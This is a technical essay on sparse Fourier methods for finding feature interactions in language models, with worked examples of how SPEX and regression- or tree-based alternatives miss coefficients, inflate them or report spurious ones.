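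Butler and colleagues provide more evidence of missed terms. They gave SPEX, ProxySPEX and the LASSO equal numbers of masks on sentiment, DROP, HotpotQA and an image-captioning task. As the number of masks grew, R² levelled off for the LASSO, which they fitted to single features only, but kept improving for ProxySPEX. SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at larger mask counts. The spectrum was the same throughout, so these differences come from the methods.

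Missed terms can't explain everything. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, SPEX could query most or all of the masks, and a plain Fourier transform of a complete set of outputs would have scored exactly 1. SPEX scored 0.87 with 108 coefficients. The remaining energy is probably in coefficients too small, or too mixed with others, for the decoder to accept, as would be expected from a partly dense spectrum. Noise is a less likely explanation because the value function scores a fixed answer without randomly sampling text. Reliably separating noise from tail energy requires querying the same mask repeatedly.

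On the sentiment task, the number of coefficients SPEX recovers falls from 370 to 82 as reviews grow from about ten words to over a thousand. For reviews of more than about 128 words, it typically recovers fewer coefficients than there are words, so many words have no effect in the surrogate. It would be wrong to conclude from the falling count that DistilBERT responds to long reviews in a simpler way than to short ones.

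A limit in the algorithm explains this at least as well. SPEX divides the spectrum among the same 768 measured sums for every review length. A longer review puts more coefficients into each sum, and each word typically has a smaller effect, so fewer coefficients stand out. The falling R² fits this explanation, since a spectrum that was becoming sparser should get easier to recover.

DistilBERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a review of over 1,024 words must be cut or split before the model can score it. If the review was cut, every word after the cut has a coefficient of exactly zero, which makes the spectrum sparser for reasons unrelated to how the model combines words.

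Kang and colleagues also report the number of recovered coefficients as a fraction of all 2^n possible ones. This fraction falls to about 10^−302 for the longest reviews, nearly all because 2^n grows so large. Any method that returns a list short enough to read will produce a tiny fraction, whether or not the list describes the model.

### Two hundred coefficients, and hierarchy

The decision trees that ProxySPEX fits can contain many thousands of Fourier coefficients. Butler and colleagues found that the largest 200 or so predicted about as well as the full set, both for sentiment analysis of 256–512-word reviews and for image captioning with 60–85 features (48 image patches plus the words of the caption).

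The 200 coefficients are compared with the fitted trees, so if the trees explain 70% of the variance, the coefficients also explain about 70%, and the result does not describe the other 30%. On the sentiment task, 200 coefficients is fewer than one per word, so the shortened list has to leave some words out. The trees may have found nothing for those words because their individual effects were too small to detect with the available masks. A dense tail of such small effects would produce the same plateau at 200 coefficients as a sparse spectrum.

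In the same paper, Butler and colleagues also shortened spectra recovered by SPEX this way, and they describe R² as rising steadily with the number of coefficients kept.

ProxySPEX also relies on hierarchy, meaning that when a high-order coefficient is large, the coefficients on its subsets tend to be large too. Butler and colleagues measure this with a direct subset rate. For each feature set with one of the k largest coefficients, they find what fraction of the subsets formed by removing one feature are also in the top k, then average these fractions. The rate stayed above 80% for every k they plotted.

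Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on a sample of 20 inputs from the sentiment and captioning tasks until R² passed 0.9, so the rate describes only spectra that SPEX can recover well. At its usual settings, SPEX averaged an R² of only 0.76 on reviews of 256–511 words, so reaching 0.9 on such reviews required more masks, easier reviews, or both. The sample would exclude inputs with dense or high-order spectra, where an analyst most needs to know whether hierarchy holds.

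A high rate is also easy to get, because a single feature scores 100% whenever the empty set is in the list, which it nearly always is. Suppose the list has 100 entries: the empty set, 60 single features and 39 pairs. If only one feature of each pair is in the list, the rate is still (61 + 19.5)/100, or 80.5%.

Butler and colleagues report two more measures. The staircase rate is the share of sets that can be built up one feature at a time without leaving the list. It was close to 100% in their data, but my invented list would also score 100%. The strict rate is the share of sets whose subsets are all on the list, and my invented list would score 61%. In the real data the strict rate fell as k grew, though Butler and colleagues still read it as strong support for hierarchy.

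So hierarchy is plausible for these two tasks, where the models were DistilBERT and the image–text model CLIP. There is no comparable measurement for the question-answering tasks, where high-order energy is larger. It is also unclear which language models Butler and colleagues used for those tasks, because they name two Llama models with 8 billion parameters in the main text but the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX paper in the appendix.

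### Attention heads and training examples

There is less evidence about internal components. The main study is the ProxySPEX experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Butler and colleagues separately studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32, with 96 heads in each group.

After zeroing the removed heads, they divided the layer's remaining attention output by the share of heads kept, so a layer with half its heads had that output doubled. The value function was accuracy on 120 US history questions. For each group they drew 5,000 random masks, at about 1.7 seconds per mask, and fitted both ProxySPEX and a LASSO on single heads.

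Butler and colleagues used each surrogate to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning, and tested the pruned models on the 111 remaining questions. ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy than the LASSO's or the best of 5,000 random choices. They also divided the energy of the fitted spectrum into single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Interactions, especially those within a layer, had a markedly larger share of the energy in the later layers.

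The study reports no R² on held-out masks, so we can't tell how much of the variance in accuracy the fitted trees captured. The energy shares add up to the energy of those trees, which may have captured 90% of the variance or 20%. If the captured part differs between layer groups, the apparent trend with depth could come from the fit. Testing on another 1,000 masks would have taken under half an hour per group.

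The pruning result shows that the surrogate contains useful information, but choosing good heads to keep requires only a rough ranking of a few configurations, which a surrogate can provide even if it misses most of the spectrum. The test is also small, with 111 questions. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, although comparing methods on the same questions makes differences somewhat easier to detect.

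The rescaling complicates the finding about interactions within a layer. A random mask keeps 16 of a layer's 32 heads on average, but 13 or 19 is common, which gives scaling factors of about 2.5 and 1.7. Removing one head changes how strongly every other head in its layer counts, which creates interactions within the layer even if the heads otherwise work independently. The same rescaling applies at every depth, so it doesn't directly explain why the share grows, though later layers could be more sensitive to it. Repeating the experiment without rescaling would show how much it contributes.

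Aghilar and colleagues fully enumerated ten heads in GPT-2 small, but they did not report the energy at each order either. Published work therefore gives good reason to think that heads interact, but it contains very few measurements of how sparse those interactions are.

There is even less evidence for training examples. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, using 300,000 models that other researchers had already trained on random halves of the data. They show plausible interacting pairs for randomly chosen test images, such as redundant near-duplicates, but report no R² for the surrogates. They had six masks per feature, compared with 52 in the attention-head study.

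## Aliasing errors in sparse Fourier transforms

The scheme behind SPEX goes back to *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (Scheibler, Haghighatshoar and Vetterli, 2013), and *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) extended it to noisy outputs. The scheme deliberately merges coefficients into sums, and works if each sum contains at most one large coefficient. In a dense spectrum, a sum often contains several large coefficients, or one large coefficient and many small ones whose total is about as large.

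### Bins, shifts and peeling

SPEX draws b random strings of n bits and combines them by exclusive-or in every possible way, which gives 2^b base masks. If the parity functions on two feature sets agree on all of these masks, the outputs contain only the sum of the two coefficients. A Fourier transform of the 2^b outputs therefore returns 2^b sums, called bins:

$$U(j)=\sum_{S\ \text{in bin}\ j}F(S)$$

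This merging is called aliasing. With 100 features and b = 8, each of the 256 bins is the sum of about 2^92 coefficients, of which about 310,000 have order five or lower. Scheibler and colleagues picture the three-feature case as a cube with a mask at each corner. Querying only the four masks on one face adds up the coefficients in pairs, along the edges perpendicular to that face.

A bin's reading gives a sum without showing which set dominates it. To find the set, the algorithm repeats the queries with some features flipped, so that kept features become removed ones and vice versa. If P is the set of flipped features, the reading becomes

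$$U_P(j)=\sum_{S\ \text{in bin}\ j}(-1)^{|S\cap P|}F(S)$$

Each bin still contains the same sets, but some of the signs change. If a bin contains only one coefficient, flipping feature i changes the sign of the reading exactly when i belongs to the set. One shifted copy per feature would therefore identify the whole set.

SPEX needs fewer copies because it flips many features at once, in patterns from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code. For 93–215 features, it reads each bin 41 times, once unshifted and 40 times shifted. With three independent groups of 256 base masks, the total is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries.

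The decoder turns each bin's readings into a feature set in four steps:

1. It compares the sign of each shifted reading with the sign of the unshifted one. The resulting string of bits should be the signature of the dominant set, meaning the sign pattern that a lone coefficient on that set would produce.
2. It looks for a low-order set whose signature is close to those bits, and checks that this set really belongs to the bin.
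3. It scores how well the readings match the signature, and accepts the set if the score exceeds 0.9.
4. It estimates the coefficient by multiplying each reading by the matching sign of the signature and averaging.

The algorithm then subtracts the accepted coefficient from the bins that contain it in all three groups and tries those bins again, a process called peeling. A bin that held two large coefficients may hold only one after the subtraction, so recovering one coefficient can make it possible to recover others.

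### Two coefficients in one bin

Suppose f has three features and only two nonzero coefficients, 0.5 on {1,2} and 0.3 on {1,2,3}. The base masks vary features 1 and 2 but never keep feature 3, so both coefficients fall into the same bin. The shifts flip one feature at a time.

| Shift | From {1,2} | From {1,2,3} | Bin reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| feature 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
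| feature 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| feature 3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The reading changes sign for features 1 and 2 but not for feature 3, so the decoder picks {1,2}. It estimates the coefficient as (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/4 = 0.65. The score is the normalised correlation between the readings and the signature, which is 1 for a lone coefficient. Here it is 2.6/(2 × 1.4) = 0.93, and the decoder accepts {1,2}.

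Subtracting 0.65 leaves 0.15, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.45. These signs correctly identify {1,2,3}, but the decoder rejects this candidate because its score is 0.87. The final list has one inflated coefficient and omits the other. The surrogate's R² is 1 − (0.15² + 0.3²)/0.34, or about 0.67. The recovered energy, 0.4225, is larger than the variance of f, 0.34, which is one way to detect the error.

The second score is 0.87 whatever the size of the missing coefficient, because the remainder is proportional to it. This bin can therefore never yield {1,2,3} after yielding {1,2}.

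Small changes to the example can make the decoder fail. If the second coefficient is 0.4, the first score is 0.896, just below the threshold, so the decoder recovers nothing and R² drops to 0. If it is −0.3, the two coefficients partly cancel in the first three readings, and the resulting score of 0.80 is also rejected.

The bin fails even though the 16 queries include all eight possible masks, some more than once. An ordinary Fourier transform of the same data would have returned both coefficients exactly. Refitting the coefficient of {1,2} by least squares restores 0.5 and raises R² to 0.74, but it can't restore a set that is not on the list. The refit restores 0.5 only if it counts each distinct mask once. If it keeps all 16 rows, the masks without feature 3 outnumber those with it 12 to 4, and the refit returns 0.65 again.

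In general, the estimate from a bin is

$$\hat F(S)=F(S)+\sum_{T\ne S}\rho(S,T)\,F(T)$$

where T runs over the other sets in the bin, and ρ is the share of readings on which the two signatures agree minus the share on which they disagree. In the example ρ is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so half of the 0.3 leaks into the estimate for {1,2}.

With SPEX's codes, there is usually almost no leakage, because two unrelated signatures disagree on about half of the readings and ρ is near zero. The score is then 0.5/√0.34 = 0.86, and the decoder rejects the bin, so merging unrelated sets tends to hide coefficients without inflating them. However, the code guarantees only that the signatures of two sets differing by d features disagree on at least 11 − d readings. For 93–215 features and d = 1, that is 10 of the 41 readings, which allows a ρ of about 0.5, as in the example.

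Two sets that differ by one feature share a bin in a group whenever none of the group's base masks change that feature. With b = 8, the probability of this is 1/256 for any given feature. With 1,000 features, each group therefore has about four such features, and adding any of them to a set S gives a set in the same bin as S. The hierarchy that Butler and colleagues report would make these collisions more harmful, because both sets would often have large coefficients.

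The other mask groups can correct the error from a merger. Suppose {1,2} and {1,2,3} share a bin in one group and are alone in their bins in the other two. The three estimates for {1,2} are 0.65, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.55. After SPEX subtracts 0.55 for {1,2} and 0.3 for {1,2,3}, all three bins for {1,2} appear to contain a single coefficient of −0.05. The next round adds this correction and gives exactly 0.5. One merger in an otherwise sparse spectrum therefore causes little error. The error persists when the corresponding bins in the other groups are also crowded.

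### The acceptance score in SPEX

The scores above are normalised correlations that include the unshifted reading. Kang and colleagues' pseudocode instead multiplies the readings by the signature, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared readings. For a lone coefficient F this gives 1/F, which depends on the units of the output, so a coefficient of 2 would fail the 0.9 threshold and a negligible one of 0.001 would pass. With this formula, the example's first score would be 1.33, or 0.13 if every output were ten times larger.

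A threshold of 0.9 makes sense for either the normalised correlation or its square, because neither can exceed 1. The square is the share of the bin's energy that the signature explains. With the squared score, the example's first score is 0.86, so the decoder rejects the bin. If the second coefficient is lowered from 0.3 to 0.2, the squared score rises to 0.92 and the decoder accepts {1,2} with an inflated coefficient of 0.6. The same error can therefore occur with either score, but over a different range of coefficients.

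The pseudocode also sums the estimates from different groups, whereas the text averages them. Averaging must be right, because summing would count a coefficient three times if it were alone in its bin in all three groups, and each round of subtraction would then double the remaining error. Anyone who implements SPEX from the paper should settle both points before interpreting the output.

Older tests would have caught the merged bin in the example. Scheibler and colleagues divide each shifted reading by the unshifted one and accept the bin only if every ratio is exactly 1 or −1. Here the last ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so their test reports a collision. On a real model, however, every bin contains some small coefficients, so the exact test would reject every bin. Li and colleagues allow a residual consistent with random noise of known size, but the size of the interference from a dense tail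 isn't known in advance. SPEX avoids this problem with a relative threshold that allows any mismatch up to 19% of the bin's energy, and it therefore accepts the merged bin.

### An interaction that is not there

An exact test can also accept a false set. Let f be 0.5 when the mask keeps all three features or none, and −0.5 otherwise. Each pair then has a coefficient of 0.25, the average is −0.25, and {1,2,3} has a coefficient of zero. If the base masks of a group never keep any of the three features, and the shifts flip one at a time, the readings in the bin that contains these sets are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5. A single coefficient of 0.5 on {1,2,3} would produce the same readings. The ratios of the last three readings to the first are all −1, the score is a perfect 1, and the decoder reports a three-way interaction that does not exist. Used as a surrogate, this term has an R² of −1.67.

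Scheibler and colleagues prove that their test finds collisions by assuming that the coefficients come from a continuous distribution, so that such coincidences have probability zero. Logical rules such as ANDs, ORs and majorities violate this assumption because many of their coefficients are exactly equal in size, and a network that implements such a rule will have nearly equal ones. More varied shifts protect better against these coincidences. For example, flipping features 1 and 2 together would give −0.5 here, but +0.5 for a real three-way coefficient.

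### Too many large coefficients

Peeling can stall even if every decoding decision is perfect. With K large coefficients and B bins per group, a bin contains K/B of them on average. Let x be the chance that peeling has not yet removed a coefficient, as seen from one of its bins. This happens only if both of its other bins still contain something else, so from one round to the next

$$x_{\text{new}}=\left(1-e^{-xK/B}\right)^2$$

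Repeated application brings x to zero only if B is at least about 0.4073K. Li and colleagues prove that with three groups of at least that many bins, peeling recovers all K coefficients with high probability. Their proof assumes that the nonzero coefficients are at random positions, that K is at most the cube root of 2^n, and that an oracle identifies every bin that contains a single coefficient. With 256 bins per group, the limit is about 628 coefficients.

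Recovery fails abruptly beyond the limit. With 600 large coefficients, only about a quarter are alone in at least one bin at the start, but peeling eventually recovers the rest. With 700, the same recursion stops with about two thirds of the coefficients unrecovered. These figures apply to large systems, and the transition is less sharp with only 256 bins.

Three groups may not be enough for short inputs. Li and colleagues' theorem uses six groups once K exceeds the cube root of 2^n, which is only 32 for 15 features. SPEX uses three groups at every input length. Its base masks are random, unlike those in the theorem, so the exact threshold does not apply to it. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work.

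### The limit on order

The BCH code gives a precise limit on order. The decoder treats a feature set and its signature bits as one long codeword, but it observes only the signature bits. It fills the part that lists the features with zeros, so every feature in the set counts as an error. A code that corrects t errors therefore guarantees recovery only if

$$\text{wrong signature bits}+\text{order of the set}\le t$$

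Kang and colleagues set t = 5. The guarantee then covers a pair with up to three wrong bits, but covers a set of five features only if no bits are wrong. It does not cover a set of six, even when that set is alone in a noiseless bin.

SPEX can sometimes correct more wrong bits than the guarantee covers, because its decoder also tries flipping the bits whose readings are closest to zero, which are the most likely to be wrong. This does not help with a sixth-order set in a clean bin, where all the readings have the same size and all the bits are right, so the errors come entirely from the features themselves.

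A feature set larger than the limit will usually be missing from the list, because the decoder either fails or finds a candidate that the later checks reject. Its coefficient also stays in its bin in all three groups, so an unrecovered parity of ten features, for example, interferes with the other terms in those bins.

At any order, the decoder compares every other sign with the sign of the unshifted reading, so if interference reverses that sign, all the correct bits become wrong. Li and colleagues protect against this in the version of SPRIGHT with the fewest queries by repeating the unshifted measurements and taking a majority vote. This averages out random noise but doesn't remove interference from other coefficients, which is the same in every repeat when the model is deterministic.

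### A diffuse tail

Suppose a few coefficients are large and the remaining energy E is spread over a very long tail of small ones. Each group spreads this tail over its 2^b bins, so a typical bin receives E/2^b. The signs of the small coefficients change from one shifted copy to the next, so the tail behaves much like random noise with variance E/2^b in each bin. If f has variance 1, E = 0.3 and b = 8, the noise has a standard deviation of √(0.3/256) = 0.034.

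The tail adds little to each bin, but individual coefficients are small too. A lone coefficient F in such a bin scores about F/√(F² + E/2^b). To score 0.9, F must be at least 0.07 here, or 2.06 times the standard deviation of the tail's contribution to the bin. The 70% of the variance outside the tail can contain at most 140 coefficients of that size.

SPEX's authors tested b = 4, 6 and 8. For 93–215 features and E = 0.3, the limits are:

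| b | Queries | Peeling limit on large coefficients | Standard deviation from the tail | Smallest coefficient likely to pass | Most coefficients of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,968 | 39 | 0.137 | 0.28 | 8 |
| 6 | 7,872 | 157 | 0.068 | 0.14 | 35 |
| 8 | 31,488 | 628 | 0.034 | 0.07 | 140 |

Detecting coefficients half as large takes four times as many queries. Once the tail holds more than about 9% of the variance, it limits the number of recoverable coefficients more tightly than peeling does. For example, 200 equal coefficients sharing 70% of the variance would be well below peeling's limit at b = 8. But each coefficient would be only 0.059, with a typical score of 0.87, so SPEX would probably miss most of them.

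The number of recovered coefficients may therefore reflect the tail more than the model. On DROP paragraphs of 64–127 words, SPEX recovered 56 coefficients on average and left about half of the variance unexplained. Treating all the unexplained variance as a tail limits the number of recovered coefficients to about 63. The closeness of the two numbers is only suggestive, since these are averages over inputs and the coefficients differ in size.

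The tail also makes high-order interactions harder to recover. For a coefficient at the threshold, interference gives each signature bit about a 2% chance of being wrong. If the unshifted reading has the right sign, a pair still decodes about 99% of the time, because it can tolerate three errors in 40 bits. A set of five features needs all 40 bits to be right, which happens about 45% of the time. Trying alternative bits narrows this gap, but whenever the spectrum has a substantial tail, a recovered list dominated by single features and pairs is partly an artefact of the decoder.

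False interactions from a diffuse tail alone should be very rare. For noise to pass as an interaction, all 41 readings would have to match the signature of one of the roughly 310,000 low-order candidates in the bin. If the readings are independent and Gaussian, the chance of this is below one in a billion per bin. Averaging over 41 readings also reduces the tail's effect on an accepted coefficient to about 0.005. A diffuse tail mostly causes missed coefficients, while inflated and false ones come from a few large coefficients in the same bin or from earlier mistakes.

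### How a wrong subtraction spreads

When SPEX accepts {1,2} at 0.65, it subtracts 0.65 from one bin in each of the other two groups. The true contribution to those bins is 0.5, so each is left with an error of −0.15. If a bin contains nothing else, SPEX detects the −0.15 in the next round and corrects the estimate, as in the three-group calculation above.

Suppose instead that one of these bins also contains a real coefficient of 0.2 on {4,5}. After a correct subtraction, it would be the only coefficient left in the bin and would have a perfect score. With the error, its score is about 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.8, so the decoder rejects it, and a merger in one group has hidden an unrelated interaction in another. The error adds 0.0225 to the bin's energy, about 19 times what a tail of E = 0.3 contributes.

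A false set does similar damage, because subtracting a coefficient that isn't there adds it, with the opposite sign, to two other bins. The algorithm can notice and undo this mistake when bins are quiet. A dense spectrum has few quiet bins, so mistakes persist and cause further rejections.

Computer scientists have analysed this problem for more general measurements, which may combine the unknown numbers with any weights. In *ℓ₂/ℓ₂ Sparse Recovery via Weighted Hypergraph Peeling*, Fischer and Nakos (2025) identify two obstacles to peeling when there is a tail.

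The first is that some large entries never become recoverable, because all their bins contain too much tail energy. They show that the chance of this is at most a constant times the expected tail energy per bin divided by the entry's own energy. An entry only slightly above the tail level is therefore at serious risk, while the bound is a hundred times smaller for an entry with a hundred times the energy. The expected energy lost this way stays small compared with the tail.

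The second obstacle is that errors from imperfect subtractions accumulate. In the worst case, a constant number of recoveries from a bin can leave too much error in it for any further recovery. Abandoning such bins would lose a constant fraction of the large entries. Fischer and Nakos solve this by using the bins only to identify the large entries, and estimating their values from a separate set of measurements that is more accurate on average. SPEX estimates each value from the same bins that identified the set, so a merger that causes a decoding error also distorts the amount subtracted.

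### Why the original SPRIGHT failed on language models

Kang and colleagues built SPEX on SPRIGHT and report that the original SPRIGHT algorithm "fails for all problems we consider". They do not say which part failed, but SPRIGHT's assumptions suggest some likely causes.

For very sparse spectra, Li and colleagues use base masks that vary b features and leave the others at zero. This spreads the nonzero coefficients evenly across bins if they are randomly distributed among all 2^n sets, since a random subset of 100 features has about 50 members. Interactions in language models tend to involve far fewer features. With 100 features and b = 8, about 85% of pairs include none of the eight features that a group of masks varies, so they all fall into the same bin. About 58% of pairs share that bin in all three groups, so peeling can't separate them.

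SPEX replaces these masks with random ones, which spread low-order sets roughly evenly over the bins. It also saves queries by exploiting the sets' low order. For 100 features and 256 bins per group, the version of SPRIGHT that needs fewer queries would take about 307,000 with the settings from Li and colleagues' experiments, compared with 31,488 for SPEX. SPRIGHT needs more because its shifts must be able to identify sets of any size.

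The other changes deal with interference. SPRIGHT's analysis assumes that all nonzero coefficients have the same absolute value and that the noise is independent, with a known variance. SPEX estimates real-valued coefficients, replaces the known noise level with a relative score, and tries alternative values for doubtful bits. Li and colleagues had tested noise robustness on synthetic functions of 14 features with 10, 20 or 40 equal-sized coefficients at random positions, plus random noise. Those tests matched the assumptions, so they did not expose the failure on language models.

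### Guarantees for spectra with a tail

Other algorithms come with guarantees for any spectrum. Cheraghchi and Lyu (2026), in *A Nonadaptive Sparse Fourier Transform in Every Dimension*, prove that their method returns k coefficients whose total squared error, with probability at least 90%, satisfies

$$\text{error}\le(1+\varepsilon)\times\text{energy outside the best }k\text{ coefficients}$$

This version requires an estimate of the tail energy. Without one, Cheraghchi and Lyu prove the same bound with an unspecified constant in place of 1 + ε. The number of queries grows like (k/ε²) × n × log(k/ε). They note that Amrollahi and colleagues had already achieved the 1 + ε bound for parity functions in 2019 without a tail estimate. They contrast these results with SPRIGHT and its predecessor, which depend on random positions and particular noise models. They do not address practical performance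 or optimise the constants in their query counts.

For a function with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a tail of 0.3 and ε = 0.1 guarantee an R² of at least 0.67. The bound becomes uninformative as the tail grows. For example, a bent function of ten features has 1,024 coefficients of equal size, so the best 50 hold only about 5% of the energy. The bound then allows an error of 1.1 × 0.95, or about 1.05 times the total energy of f. Even a surrogate with no terms meets this guarantee, because its error equals the total energy.

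Even a perfect algorithm could not produce a meaningful short list of interactions for this function, because any 50 of its coefficients are as good as any other 50. Two runs could return lists with no interaction in common, and both would be optimal.

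## Missed and spurious interactions in regression and tree-based recovery

The LASSO and ProxySPEX use random masks, which avoids the mergers that occur in SPEX. The parity functions of any two feature sets disagree on about half of a large random sample, so the outputs contain enough information to tell the sets apart. But every estimated coefficient has a sampling error, and with millions of possible sets, a method must either check them all or use a shortcut to choose which to check.

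### Leaving out the higher orders

The direct approach is to list every set of up to d features and fit all their coefficients at once:

$$\min_{\hat F}\ \sum_m\Big(f(m)-\sum_{|S|\le d}\hat F(S)(-1)^{|S\cap m|}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{|S|\le d}|\hat F(S)|$$

The first sum runs over the queried masks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kang and colleagues suggest this LASSO when the list is short enough to write out. They found it usually predicts better than the Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shapley regressions, which fit AND terms.

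The list omits all terms above order d. Because parity functions are orthogonal when every mask is equally likely, the omitted terms don't bias the fitted coefficients. In a random sample of masks, they act as noise with variance equal to their energy.

This holds only when all masks count equally. Methods that estimate Shapley values often use the Shapley kernel instead, which gives a mask that keeps s of n features the weight

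$$w(s)=\frac{1}{s(n-s)\binom{n}{s}}$$

and requires an exact fit on the full and empty masks. For a two-feature example, take "never" and "fails" with "impress" removed. The outputs are 0 with neither word, −2 with "never", −4 with "fails" and 4 with both, and the pair's coefficient is 2.5. Fitting a constant and one term per word, without the pair, gives:

| Weighting of the masks | Constant | never | fails |
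|---|---|---|---|
| All masks equal | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley kernel | 2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Each word kept with probability 3/4 | −1.125 | −2.75 | −1.75 |

Under the Shapley kernel, the pair's entire coefficient of 2.5 is added to the constant. The fitted function is exact when both words or neither are present, but it is off by 5 when only one is. The single-word terms don't change. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that whenever the weights are symmetric and every mask is paired with its complement, a regression fits the odd-order and even-order terms separately. A pair is an even-order term, so omitting it doesn't affect the single-feature coefficients. Omitting a triple, which is odd-order, adds a third of its coefficient to each of its three features. That is correct for a Shapley value, which is meant to divide interactions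 among features, but wrong for anyone who reads the result as the feature's own Fourier coefficient.

An analyst might choose the weighting in the last row to avoid half-empty prompts. This weighting is not symmetric, so half of the pair's coefficient moves into each word's coefficient with its sign reversed. Keeping "never" now appears to raise the score by 5.5 instead of 3. This is the correct average effect when "fails" is present three quarters of the time, but much of it comes from the interaction between the two words.

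The same confusion of effects occurs in fractional factorial experiments, which test only some combinations of factors. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that these designs need fewer runs but leave some higher-order interactions unestimated, and that experimenters use subject knowledge to decide which ones to neglect. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a Shapley estimator that uses such a design and treats every interaction of order five or more as zero. It did very well on several models made of decision trees, but on two neural networks, a DistilBERT and an image classifier, its mean squared error was 35 and 41 times that of their own method. They attribute the larger errors to energy above order five. The SPEX results on short reviews suggest otherwise, since sets of up to four words explained practically all the variance of a DistilBERT. A different output scale could account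 for the disagreement.

### Coefficients that arise by chance

Suppose f has variance 1, and a regression on 5,000 random masks leaves 0.4 of it unexplained. Each coefficient then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.4/5{,}000}\approx 0.009$$

For a single set chosen in advance, an estimate of 0.03 would be convincing. But 100 features have 166,750 non-empty sets of up to three, and nearly all of their true coefficients may be negligible. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the number of negligible sets that pass a given cut-off is:

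| Cut-off in standard errors | Size of coefficient | False sets expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.018 | 7,600 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 450 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.1 |

The largest of M such errors is about √(2 ln M) standard errors. For 166,750 sets, that is 4.9 standard errors, so the largest coefficient produced by chance alone is about 0.044, or slightly less in a typical run. Real coefficients can easily be this small. For example, if 310 equal coefficients shared the other 60% of the variance, each would be 0.044.

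About 97% of the candidates are triples, so nearly all the false sets are triples too, and a list full of chance findings looks like evidence of higher-order structure.

Raising the maximum interaction order to five increases the number of candidates to 79 million, but it raises the largest chance value only to about 0.054. Using 50% more masks would bring that value back to 0.044. The obstacle is computation, because a table of 79 million parity functions evaluated on 5,000 masks has 4 × 10^11 entries.

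When a full search by regression is computationally feasible, it can detect smaller coefficients than SPEX from the same number of queries. With 31,488 random masks and 0.3 of the variance unexplained, it could distinguish coefficients of about 0.02 from chance, while SPEX needs about 0.07, because regression pools all the masks and SPEX needs a coefficient to stand out within a single bin. This may be why regression did slightly better than SPEX on HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 63 sentences.

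### What a cross-validated penalty does

When the parity functions are nearly orthogonal, the LASSO penalty reduces the size of every estimate by λ/2N and sets any estimate smaller than that to zero. A penalty strong enough to remove all the chance coefficients above would also shrink a real coefficient of 0.10 to 0.056.

Kang and colleagues choose λ by five-fold cross-validation, which fits on four fifths of the masks, predicts the rest, and repeats this for each fifth. They keep the λ that predicts best, which is usually too small to exclude the false sets. A weaker penalty improves prediction a lot because it shrinks the real coefficients less, while each false set it lets in worsens it only slightly.

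For example, suppose 60 real coefficients of 0.10 account for 60% of the variance and a diffuse tail accounts for the rest. The cut-off that best balances the two kinds of error is about 2.9 standard errors, and about 600 false sets pass it. The list then has ten false interactions for every real one, even though cross-validation has worked as intended.

In this example, ranking by size separates the real coefficients from the false ones, because after shrinkage the real ones are near 0.07 and the false ones are all below about 0.02. When the real coefficients are closer to the chance level, the two groups overlap. Refitting the selected sets by least squares on the same masks undoes the shrinkage for both groups, so each false coefficient returns to roughly the size that got it selected.

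### Spectra from boosted trees

ProxySPEX avoids listing the candidates. Butler and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Query the model on uniformly random masks.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Five-fold cross-validation chooses their number, depth and learning rate.
3. Compute the exact Fourier spectrum of the fitted trees and keep only the largest coefficients.
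4. Optionally, refit the coefficients of the remaining sets to the masked outputs by regression, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

The third step works upwards from the leaves. A leaf has one coefficient, its own value, on the empty set. Where a tree splits on feature i, let L and R be the spectra of the branches in which i is removed and kept. The spectrum above the split is then

$$F(S)=\frac{L(S)+R(S)}{2},\qquad F(S\cup\{i\})=\frac{L(S)-R(S)}{2}$$

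The four outputs from the earlier example can be the leaves of a tree that splits on "never" and then on "fails". The branch without "never" has leaves 0 and −4, so its coefficients are −2 for the empty set and 2 for "fails". The branch with "never" has leaves −2 and 4, so its coefficients are 1 and −3. Combining the branches gives −0.5 for the empty set, −1.5 for "never", −0.5 for "fails" and 2.5 for the pair, the same coefficients as the full transform.

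The extraction computes the trees' coefficients exactly, so any errors come from the trees. Trees can produce a false interaction even when the output is additive. For example, if a tree splits on feature j only in the branch that keeps feature i, the formula gives j half of its true coefficient and gives the pair {i, j} a false coefficient of the same size. Later trees can correct this, but training may stop before the correction is complete.

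A hierarchical spectrum from ProxySPEX is weak evidence that the model itself is hierarchical, because a path through a tree normally produces coefficients on the subsets of its features as well as on the full set. Butler and colleagues avoided this circularity by measuring hierarchy on spectra from SPEX.

### Why greedy splitting needs lower-order signals

A tree-fitting algorithm chooses one split at a time, each time taking the one that most reduces the squared error. With uniform masks, a first split on feature i reduces the variance by exactly F({i})². In the two-word example, this reduction is 2.25 for "never" and 0.25 for "fails", so the tree splits on "never" first. Splitting both branches on "fails" then removes another 6.5, of which 6.25 is the energy of the pair. The tree thus reaches the interaction through the single-word effect of "never", without searching for pairs.

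A pure parity of two or more features offers no such lead, because a first split on any feature leaves the same average output in both halves of the masks and so has zero gain. For a parity of five features, the gain stays at zero until the path contains four of the five. Sampling error also makes some irrelevant features look slightly useful. If the early splits are effectively random among 100 features, a path of four splits contains four of the right features about once in 780,000 tries. For a parity of two features, the first split only has to pick one of the two, which happens once in 50 tries.

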